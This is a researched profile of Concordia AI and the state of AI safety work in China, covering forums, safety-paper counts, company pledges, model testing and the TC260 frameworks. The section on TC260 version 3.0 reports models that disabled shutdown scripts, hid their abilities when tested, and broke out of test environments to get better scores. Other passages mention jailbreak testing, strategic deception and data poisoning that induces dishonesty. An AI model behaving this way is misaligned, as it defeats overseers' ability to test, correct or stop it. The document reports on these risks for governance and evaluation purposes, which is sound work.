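# Fang Liang and Concordia AI on the state of AI safety in China

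## Fang Liang's work at Concordia AI

Fang Liang (方亮), also written Liang Fang, works on AI governance at Concordia AI (安远AI), a social enterprise in Beijing that advises, organizes meetings and publishes on the safety of advanced AI. Concordia reports in English and Chinese on what Chinese researchers, companies and officials are doing about the risks of AI. It also works with many of the people and institutions it reports on, which matters when judging how reliable its accounts are.

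Fang's public record consists of one panel and one publication. On 5 July 2024, Fang chaired a roundtable on AI governance at the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, where Concordia AI gave Fang's title as Senior Governance Lead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), a guide for developers who release their models for anyone to download, lists Fang as one of eight contributors. No account has come to light of Fang's education, earlier career or duties as Senior Governance Lead, nor has any press quotation or record of Fang taking part in Concordia's 2025 and 2026 forums.

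Other Concordia work is credited to other people. Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse wrote Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad sign most of the recent briefs in its newsletter. Concordia also co-wrote *Responsible Open-Sourcing of Foundation Models*, a report on a similar subject to the 2026 guide, but nothing found so far links it to Fang.

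### Terms and institutions

The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety and AI security. AI safety, as Concordia AI defines it, means protecting people from harm that AI systems could cause, whether through accident or misuse. AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, which includes guarding a trained model's files, its data and the buildings where it is developed. A Chinese committee with 人工智能安全 in its title may deal with either or both. When the context does not make the meaning clear, Concordia translates the term as "AI safety/security".

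The ambiguity can mislead foreign readers. Concordia found in 2024 that several influential Chinese industry associations had set up committees or projects on AI safety and security, but that these focused on protecting data and controlling the content that models produce, with the dangers of the most advanced models a secondary concern. A foreign reader who saw only the English word "safety" in the committees' names would have overestimated how much work on those dangers was under way.

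Concordia focuses mainly on those dangers. It uses "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models and narrower systems with dangerous abilities, such as some models for bioengineering. Misuse means deliberately using such a system to do harm, for instance to mount a cyberattack or build a weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

Three Chinese bodies come up often in this field. TC260 is the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, including those for AI. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under the industry ministry and also develops tests for AI models. The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) is a government-backed industry body that works closely with CAICT.

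### What Concordia does

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a short conference biography. GovAI's *Brian Tse*, an undated profile, describes him as head of "Concordia Consulting", apparently an earlier name, and as the writer of the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter.

One of Concordia AI's three areas of work is advice within China. AIIA chose Concordia as deputy chief expert of its AI Safety Governance Committee, which lets it take part in the industry's own discussions. In December 2023, Concordia released a draft report in Chinese on best practices for frontier developers. It wrote the report with two Tsinghua University institutes and the governance centre of Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institution.

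Concordia also works to build up technical safety research. In June 2023 it co-hosted a full-day forum on safety and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, and it organised what it describes as China's first fellowship programme on the subject. It has since moved from convening researchers to testing models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab thanked Concordia for carrying out the biological and chemical part of its risk evaluation. Concordia also runs a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models, and launched the second version at WAIC on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

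The remaining area is international cooperation. According to *Kwan Yee Ng*, a staff profile from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ng manages Concordia's dealings with the United Nations, the global AI summits and "Track 2" dialogues, in which experts from outside government meet. Concordia AI reported that at the 2024 Seoul summit, Tse called for international agreement on red lines for safety testing. He also sat on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

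### Between companies, officials and foreign readers

In a conflict-of-interest statement in its 2024 report, Concordia said that it was not funded by or affiliated with any government or political group. It disclosed that it had received consulting fees from various companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but said that none of these dealings were related to the report. It did not name the companies or give the amounts. The same report assessed the safety work of Zhipu AI, DeepSeek, Ant Group and other Chinese firms, so readers cannot tell whether any of the firms it assessed were clients. Tse's advisory work raises a similar question because, according to the Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*, he has advised some of the world's leading AI firms.

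In return, its analysts get close to people whom most foreign observers never meet. Concordia's staff were in the hall when Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC in July 2025. The organisers did not publish his full remarks, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that the speech explored some topics in more depth than the official summary. Concordia also has contacts at important institutions. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of which Chinese bodies could partner with foreign AI safety institutes (the state-backed bodies that test advanced models), puts five at the top of its list: CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, TC260, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the Beijing Academy of AI. Concordia has written reports or run events with three of them, and it has a link to CAICT through AIIA.

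The drawback is that Concordia often ends up judging its partners, and sometimes itself. For example, Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab together wrote a framework for managing frontier risks, which the lab presented at WAIC 2025. Concordia then wrote in its newsletter that the lab's new projects, including this framework, were concrete steps towards putting the lab's safety principles into practice. It disclosed the partnership, but it was still partly crediting its own work. More subtly, because Concordia exists partly to promote cooperation, it has a reason to notice agreement between China and the West before it notices the lack of it.

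Concordia has nevertheless criticised organisations whose goodwill it depends on. In 2024 it found that Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had disclosed some work on toxic content and on following users' intentions, but no testing for more dangerous abilities. In 2025 it described the safety practices that companies had disclosed through CAICT and AIIA as relatively generic. These criticisms deserve more weight than the praise, because Concordia had something to lose by publishing them. It may still have left out other criticisms, which an outsider would struggle to detect. The 2024 criticism of Zhipu is also weak evidence that Concordia would criticise the company today, because Zhipu, now called Z.AI, co-wrote the 2026 guide that credits Fang.

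### The forums in Shanghai

WAIC has become a political occasion as well as a trade event. Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2024, the first official of his rank to attend, and President Xi Jinping came in 2026. Concordia hosted a forum on AI safety there every year from 2024 to 2026.

The 2024 forum covered research, testing, policy guidance and international cooperation. On research, Bengio presented the interim findings of an international scientific report on advanced AI and stressed that current technical methods do little to reduce the risks. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, proposed that developers put 10% of their research and development effort into safety. The research panel agreed that existing alignment techniques cannot ensure that models are safe. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried most about systems that copy or improve themselves. Dawn Song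 of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted early detection of agents that adopt dangerous subgoals, such as seeking power, while pursuing the goals people gave them.

Wei Kai of CAICT, Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, spoke at the session on testing. Wei argued that independent testers provide a public good and can lower the cost of safety for companies. Meserole asked for a shared vocabulary, so that a term like "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) means the same thing everywhere. All three considered existing safety evaluations insufficient and ad hoc.

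Fang chaired the roundtable on policy guidance. In an earlier talk, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law had contrasted regulation that sorts AI systems by risk with the "value-based" strategy that, in Zhang's account, China prefers. Under that strategy, regulators separate immediate risks from uncertain future ones and weigh both against the need to develop the technology. On the panel, Zhang called China a "leading follower" in AI and concluded that its rules must help the industry grow while making clear who is legally responsible. Gaël Varoquaux of the research institute Inria described France's bet on open-source infrastructure. Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI spoke about the center's cooperation with the American AI safety institute.

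The panel's most concrete proposals were about how much safety work is enough. Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported spending one-third of AI research and development on safety and assurance, more than three times the share that Zhang Ya-Qin had named that day. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab explained the lab's "45-degree law", which says that development should follow the diagonal on a chart of capability against safety, so that each advance in capability comes with an equal advance in safety. A spending share is easy to check but doesn't guarantee results. The 45-degree law sets a target for results, but applying it requires a way to measure safety against capability, and participants in the testing session had found the available measurements inadequate. Concordia's account of the roundtable is evidence of Fang's role, but it reports only the panellists' views and none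 of Fang's.

WAIC 2025 ran from 26 to 28 July. Concordia counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance there, up from 15 the year before. It hosted one of them and published a summary on its Chinese WeChat account. It also joined the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two groups at Oxford and two Tsinghua institutes in hosting a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Participants came from industry, academia, think tanks and international organisations on four continents. They met under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not identify the speaker.

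In 2026 the event became the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, reflecting the spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Bengio and Zhou Bowen, who had both spoken in 2024, returned, as did Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill joined them. The speakers discussed global governance, open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Tse told the news outlet Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure, especially against the risks of frontier models.

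### The guide to open-weight models

During the same conference, Concordia and the research organisation FAR.AI held a workshop on governing open-weight models. The guide that credits Fang drew on discussions at this workshop and an earlier one in Paris. Five of the contributors come from Concordia and three from Z.AI. The contributors do not say who wrote what, so the guide's arguments can be attributed to the group but not to Fang in particular.

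An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, in the form of its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer doesn't release the training data or process. Tse and colleagues start from the fact that a developer can release a closed model at any time but can't undo the release of an open one. Many safety procedures assume that the developer can restrict access to the model, monitor its use and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Tse and colleagues go through the six stages of an existing framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, from identifying risks to governing them, and look for steps that depend on such control. Where a step fails for an open model, they propose a substitute.

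They write that openness has real benefits. Outside researchers can audit the models, defenders can run them on their own machines, and poorer regions can adapt them to local languages. They also describe several dangers. Malicious users can remove safeguards by further training and then share the altered copy. Other users can weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further on ordinary, harmless data. And when a developer fixes a flaw, the fix helps only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues add that running and retraining the very largest models takes so much computing power and skill that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

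The guide sets limits on risk with red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning. How much margin to leave before a line depends on where people will use the model, who might abuse it, what it can do, and how well society could absorb the harm. Because a developer cannot step in after releasing an open model, Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should trigger concern at a lower level of capability than a closed one. This conclusion is more credible coming from Z.AI, which has released open models itself and so has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

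The guide is weaker on loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Yet if people lost control of a closed model, its developer could at least try to shut it down, whereas the developer of an open model cannot reach the machines running its copies. The whole guide rests on the fact that open release cannot be undone, and that would seem to matter as much for loss of control as for misuse.

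## The "State of AI Safety in China" reports

Concordia's broadest account of the field is its report *State of AI Safety in China*, published in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. Zhou, Ng and Tse, who wrote the 2024 edition, thanked the entire Concordia team, which may include Fang, but did not credit Fang by name. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad announced the 2026 edition in Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, but it is unconfirmed who wrote that edition or those from 2023 and 2025. Fang may have contributed to the report, but no contribution is documented.

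The report covers Chinese regulation, diplomacy, technical research, company practice, expert views and public opinion. The 2024 edition is limited to the civilian risks of frontier AI and leaves out autonomous weapons and most work on protecting AI systems from attack.

### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The first edition was about 160 pages long. Concordia released it shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Tse shared it with other participants. Its main policy finding was that China had powerful tools for regulating AI, such as a registry of algorithms and security reviews, but was not using them against frontier risks.

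Concordia found that at least 13 notable Chinese labs had published preprints on AI safety over the previous year. Most of their alignment work used variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. The labs had also done internationally notable work on robustness, a model's ability to withstand attacks and unusual inputs. But Chinese researchers did not look for dangerous capabilities when they tested language models for safety.

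By May 2024, some Chinese tests of AI models covered frontier risks. Concordia AI pointed to a set of tests from Tianjin University for signs of "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models, and to one from Shanghai AI Lab with more than 200 questions on subjects including biological and chemical harm, malware and critical infrastructure. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China had built a test for the misuse of AI in chemistry. Policy had changed less, as China had signed the summit's declaration but had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the preceding six months.

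In 2023 Concordia wrote that several Chinese labs had explored interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) extensively, especially for computer vision. In 2024 it found interpretability research relatively lacking. The difference is partly due to scope, because the 2024 report counted only work on frontier models and, as Concordia pointed out, much Chinese interpretability work used smaller ones. It does not necessarily mean that Chinese researchers lost interest.

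### How Concordia counts papers and groups

For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had made a substantial contribution. It kept only those that studied frontier models, which in practice meant large general models and AI models for scientific research. This gave it a clearly defined set at the price of excluding many relevant papers on smaller models. It then sorted the papers by subject:

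- alignment;
- robustness;
- "systemic safety", which includes cyberattacks, scientific misuse and the watermarking of AI output;
- monitoring, which includes interpretability and tests for hazardous capabilities.

Concordia identified the groups behind the papers from the last two or three names on each one, because senior researchers who guide a project usually appear at the end of the author list. It calls these researchers "anchor" authors. It counted a research group as "key" if at least one member had anchored at least three papers in the set.

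The rule favours groups with one very active leader. If a professor supervises three students who each write one safety paper, the group qualifies with three papers. A group in which three professors each anchor two separate papers does not qualify, even though it has produced six.

Concordia counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the latest six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven. Alignment was the most common subject. The number of key groups fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 because the three-paper requirement was much stricter than the one for the first list. Concordia dropped five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua University whose relevant work had the same leader, and added four. Concordia said that interest was growing, and the fall in the number of groups is not evidence against this.

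Concordia also tried to judge quality by checking whether each group's anchor authors had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading machine-learning conference, or ranked in the top 2% of their subfield by citations. Eight of the 11 groups had someone with at least one of these honours, and Concordia inferred that their future safety research was likely to be good. The inference is weak because the honours cover a researcher's whole career, most of which may have nothing to do with safety, and the citation data stopped at the end of 2022. Concordia called the measures "incomplete and lagging" and urged readers to judge the papers for themselves. There is more direct evidence for a few papers. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, listed a paper on "unlearning" by ByteDance researchers among the best safety papers of 2023. In unlearning, developers try to remove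 particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model.

### The counts from 2024 to 2026

In early 2025, Concordia updated the database to mid-December 2024 for a review of the year in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2025). The most recent figures come from the July 2026 edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Period | Papers per month | Key groups |
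|---|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 (average) | 13, under a looser rule |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 (average) | 11 |
| 2024 as a whole | 18 (average) | 24 in December |
| June 2025 | about 36 (single month) | no figure |
| April 2026 | 57 (single month) | 28 |

The growth is probably real because it is so large, but its exact size is uncertain. The figures up to 2024 are averages over many months, while those for 2025 and 2026 are for single months. Researchers often rush to finish papers before conference deadlines, so one month can be well above or below the trend. EconoTimes reported the 2026 totals without explaining how they were counted, so it is unclear whether Concordia had changed its counting rule since 2024.

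The number of key groups is even harder to interpret. It more than doubled between May and December 2024, although the number of papers per month held steady through the year. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus. The increase may also reflect the longer period covered by the database, which was about 13 months in May and about 20 in December. If Concordia AI counted papers over the whole period, a researcher who anchored one every six months would have had two by May and three by December, and the group would have become "key" without publishing any faster.

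Between the end of 2024 and April 2026, by contrast, papers per month roughly tripled while the number of key groups rose only from 24 to 28. Existing groups may have become much more productive, or many of the new papers may come from people who have not anchored three papers. Concordia may also have tightened its criteria for key groups again, as it did in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab, with which Concordia works closely, co-authored roughly one paper in ten, so the output is fairly concentrated.

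Concordia's forecasts have been cautious. In early 2025 it wrote that the steady rate of publication might mean interest had levelled off after the surge that followed ChatGPT. It expected Chinese researchers to maintain their pace in 2025 and thought they might speed up if fields such as AI agents drew more attention. By June the monthly number of publications was twice the 2024 average.

Research topics had already begun to shift during 2024. Interpretability papers were still a small part of the total, but their number and share grew, and researchers increasingly used interpretability to find the parts of a model that govern safe behaviour. Others studied how to stop people from retraining a model for malicious purposes, a central problem for the open-weight models that Fang's group later wrote about. Seventeen papers had "agent" in their titles.

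### From papers to models

A count of safety papers would be more informative alongside a count of all Chinese AI papers. AI research as a whole has grown quickly, so the number of safety papers could rise while their share of the field stays constant or even falls. Concordia did not make this comparison in the 2024 edition or the review that followed.

A paper makes a model safer only if a developer uses it. Twenty of the 28 key groups in 2026 were at universities, which do not release most of the models people use. The number of company labs on the list had risen from two to five during 2024, so the gap was narrowing. But it is difficult to see how far research reaches products. In the 2024 edition, Concordia AI called companies' internal ethics and governance practices largely "a black box". For the review of 2024, it cited the lack of transparency and wrote about companies' public pledges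 instead of trying to assess those practices.

Outside evidence suggests the connection is weak, or at least that companies rarely document it. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released since 2021 and found a published safety result for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

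Concordia has since begun to measure the models themselves. Using its platform for monitoring frontier models, it reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By then, Chinese researchers were publishing several times as many safety papers as in 2023. The platform's results are a reason not to treat the number of papers as a measure of safety, though they do not show whether the papers had any effect.

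### Who pays for the research

The 2024 edition contains some of the few specific figures on public funding for AI safety in China. Concordia AI found three calls for proposals from the National Natural Science Foundation of China that included safety topics. One offered 3 million yuan (about $400,000) and devoted two of its six research directions to the alignment and evaluation of large models. Another offered 20 million yuan, with one of its 11 directions covering attacks, reliability and fairness. If the foundation divided each sum evenly among the directions, safety would have received about 1 million yuan from the first call and 1.8 million from the second. The third offered 2.6 million yuan per project, and one of its 19 directions included alignment and bias in speech models. These amounts are small, but they exclude university salaries, company budgets and computing power, which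 probably support most of the work.

Two meetings of Chinese and Western scientists called for governments and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, joined Zhang Ya-Qin in supporting a minimum share of company staff or funding for safety, between 10% and 20%. Concordia noted that this idea had previously been essentially absent from Chinese debate. The payment company Ant Group said that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models already worked on ethics, but Concordia could not verify the figure.

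Researchers outside the universities and big companies have a harder time. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, summarised by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers had "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. He argued that the rules for non-profits and the way donors give favour established institutions, while commercial safety providers need paying customers. Concordia has itself taken consulting fees from companies.

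Corvino's claim is plausible, but nobody has quantified it. Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth an estimated 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. The estimate has no separate category for AI safety. Foreign donors could in principle fill the gap, but Chinese law requires a foreign non-profit to either register an office in the country or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account.

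### Expert and public opinion

In 2023 Concordia reported that discussion of frontier risks among Chinese experts had become more mainstream within a year. Several had signed open letters about these risks from Western organisations. In its 2024 report, Concordia described the discussion spreading to more official settings. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed President Xi on AI in 2018, wrote in newspapers of the Communist Party's training school and publicity department that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. Zhu Songchun, who directs an AI institute in Beijing, spoke about loss of control to delegates of China's top political advisory body. Several influential policy advisers also began to discuss AI's risks to biological security, which Concordia described as a new subject for Chinese experts.

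These examples show that the concern has reached influential people, but not how common it is. Concordia AI acknowledged in its review of 2024 that it had focused on experts who were worried about frontier risks and that others disagreed. For a broader measure, it counted conference sessions with words such as "safety", "governance", "law" or "ethics" in their titles. At WAIC these rose from 10 of 133 forums in 2023 to 15 of 107 in 2024, nearly doubling their share. At the Zhongguancun Forum, a large science and technology conference in Beijing, no AI session had such a title in either year. The method is easy to repeat, but it would count a session on copyright law the same as one on loss of control.

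Later evidence is mixed. WAIC held its first plenary on AI safety in July 2025. Concordia AI reported that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control seems to worry official advisers less. Concordia wrote in issue 24 of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

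Concordia has acknowledged that it knows little about the general public's views on AI. It found the polls available in 2023 outdated, small and often vaguely worded. They gave weak evidence that people expected AI to do more good than harm. In one survey, respondents thought that highly advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence but still wanted scientists to develop it.

The 2024 edition added one new poll, by the state-backed news outlet The Paper, in which 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of the sample were under 35. The Paper did not clearly define "loss of control" or ask respondents to weigh the danger against the benefits. Concordia AI warned that no available poll was fully representative, and that those on frontier risks were "not at all representative". Its review of 2024 did not cover public opinion.

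The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) gives a different impression from the poll, reporting that many people in China find warnings of an AI doomsday remote and distinctly Western. The two need not conflict, since someone can agree that a disaster might happen without worrying about it.

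## Company commitments and national standards

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments launched by AIIA. The signers included the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI and the larger companies Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, which covers early 2025, called this the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. Three months before the companies signed, TC260 had published the first version of a national framework for AI safety. Neither document is binding. No signed comment by Fang on either document has been found, so the interpretations here are Concordia's.

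### The promises of 2024 and 2025

The companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously and protect their data, software and hardware. They also agreed to be more transparent, allow outside oversight and research frontier safety, especially for agents and "embodied" AI, which controls robots and other machines. CAICT then asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for testing. It pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples of how to assess risk. Concordia took this follow-up as a sign that CAICT was serious, but acknowledged that nobody could enforce the promises.

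Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 guest commentary, treats the Chinese commitments as closely matching the Seoul ones. Concordia saw more of a difference, because the Seoul text puts greater emphasis on thresholds for critical risks. Its signatories agreed to define the level of risk at which they would hold back a model. A company could keep all its December commitments, with a well-funded safety team and regular red-teaming, and still release a model regardless of the test results.

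A new version of the commitments appeared at WAIC in July 2025 under the name of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. According to AI Frontiers, the new text put marginally more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek, which had signed in 2024, did not sign the new version. The reason is unknown, and there are no reports that it has withdrawn its earlier signature. Its absence weakens the collective commitment because DeepSeek was by then the Chinese developer best known abroad.

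### Evidence of compliance

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the signers agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. AI Frontiers reported later that year that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled the commitments, though compliance elsewhere was also inconsistent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated survey by the evaluation group METR, covers 12 companies with published policies, including firms from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China.

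By December 2025 Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had disclosed more about how it assesses risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Reviewers for the index still found that companies' disclosures, in China and elsewhere, left out important kinds of risk. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.AI's model GLM-5.3, and in October it reported a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence for Kimi, the model line of the start-up Moonshot AI. Staged release is especially useful for a company that publishes its models' weights, because it gives the company time to find problems while it can still restrict access.

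These steps are consistent with the commitments, but the companies may have had other reasons for taking them, such as foreign customers or pressure from regulators. Z.AI also helped write the guide to open-weight models that credits Fang and recommends red lines, but the guide is for developers in general and does not oblige Z.AI to stop at any particular line.

The broader picture is less encouraging. Concordia criticised generic disclosures, and SemiAnalysis found few published safety results. In January 2026, more than a year after the companies had signed, CAICT itself wrote in its safety governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that defences were still at an exploratory stage and that industry urgently needed an overall framework for action.

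### Concordia's tests of the models

Outside testing can show whether models are becoming safer even when companies disclose little. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, and others measure safety, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. Concordia combines the two in a Risk Index, on which highly capable models with poor safeguards score worst.

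The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Concordia's summary of it, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, gives the rise over one year in the highest Risk Index that any model had reached:

| Risk | Rise in the record |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical | 17% |

These figures are records, so they can only rise or stay level. They show that the riskiest model became riskier, but the typical model could still have become safer.

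The safety tests are more informative about typical models, and the results were poor. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused to answer more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. On another test, which used 31 methods of "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 points. Models that reason at length before answering were far more capable than others but about equally safe, so they made up most of the riskiest group.

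Results diverged among companies that had signed the 2024 commitments. For cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, the risk indices of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology. Signing evidently did not lead to a common standard of safety, although the declines in risk at three of the companies show that developers can improve their safeguards within months.

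Loss of control is harder to test. Concordia relies partly on an honesty test, reasoning that a dishonest model could misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 points, and 30% scored below 50. Honesty is an indirect measure, since a model could answer truthfully in a test and still resist being shut down once deployed.

The platform's scores probably also understate how much riskier open-weight models are than closed ones. Concordia found the two about equally safe except in biology, where open-weight models did worse. But the scores seem to describe the models as their developers released them, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

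Concordia reported better safeguards against misuse for the first quarter of 2026, and in August it announced a severalfold rise in risk indices. Both can be true, because the index also rises when models become more capable, and safeguards may not keep pace. But the August figures came shortly after Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform. If it changed the tests or the formula, part of the rise may reflect the new method.

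### The framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia tried to supply the thresholds that the December commitments lack. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025, breaks each danger down into the environment in which people deploy the model, the source of the threat (which may be a malicious user or the model itself), and the capability that makes the harm possible. It is important to analyse these together because capability alone is a poor guide to danger. A model that can plan an attack on a power grid poses little risk on an isolated research computer, but far more if criminals can run it with access to the internet.

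The framework's red and yellow lines divide models into three zones. A developer can deploy a model in the green zone as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

Shanghai AI Lab applied this scheme to recent models in 2025, covering seven areas of risk, and found no models in the red zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research and development. Most crossed it for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or strategic deception. Concordia tested the models for biological and chemical risks, and the lab could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone for those risks.

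The lab published harder tests in February 2026. It added 17 complex scenarios for cyberattacks and found that recent reasoning models were markedly more persuasive than earlier ones. In its deception experiments, contaminating as little as 1–5% of the data made models dishonest on unrelated subjects. The lab also studied agents that go wrong as they build up their own memory and tools, and how agents behaved in online communities.

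This work brought Chinese testing closer to practice abroad. AI Frontiers noted that Shanghai AI Lab had used Inspect, the British AI safety institute's testing software, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had remarked on how similar the risks and methods were to those in Western evaluations. The framework's practical weakness is that Shanghai AI Lab can't make other developers suspend models it places in the red zone. Concordia has not shown that any company has delayed a release because of the framework. The 2025 result also covers none of the more capable models released since.

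### TC260's framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260 has issued a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version sets out the risks of AI, technical measures against them, and responsibilities for developers, users and government. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

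TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) already covered misuse, including the danger that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the use of AI in cyberattacks. TC260 told developers to keep sensitive material about such weapons out of training data and to trace what people ultimately use their systems for. It also wanted the authorities to register systems above a certain level of computing power.

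TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gave cyberattacks their own category. The committee warned that attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail. It added that an agent with a legitimate task might start an attack on its own initiative.

The treatment of loss of control changed more. Version 1.0 described it as a possibility "in the future", when AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. TC260 listed it under ethical risks, alongside discrimination and changing attitudes to work. The technical measures for that category dealt mainly with discrimination, but also included emergency controls for AI in key sectors. Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China #17* that the framework gave "substantial treatment" to frontier risks. That is fair for the passages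 on weapons but generous for those on loss of control, although a researcher at a government security centre highlighted the framework's provisions on human control.

In version 3.0, TC260 treats some of the same behaviour as a technical fault that developers have already seen. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. It warns that such behaviour could defeat human intervention and safety testing. In the preface, it also raises the possibility that self-improving AI could develop beyond human foresight and control. Version 3.0 has a fifth guiding principle, which calls for keeping AI under human control at all times. None of the four principles in version 1.0 was about keeping control of AI.

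TC260's treatment of open-weight models changed in a similar way. The closest risk in version 1.0 was that a flaw in one model could spread to others built on it. Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025 (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*), added the risk that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) called this a significant development but found the proposed remedy unsatisfying, since TC260 asked only for better assessment of how flaws spread.

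In version 3.0, TC260 said the underlying problem is that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. Two months later, Tse and colleagues based their guide on the same two points. TC260 also listed faults of closed models, whose safety rules outsiders cannot easily inspect, so it was not arguing against openness as such. The new version also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models, according to an interviewer in 华侨网's television interview transcript *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

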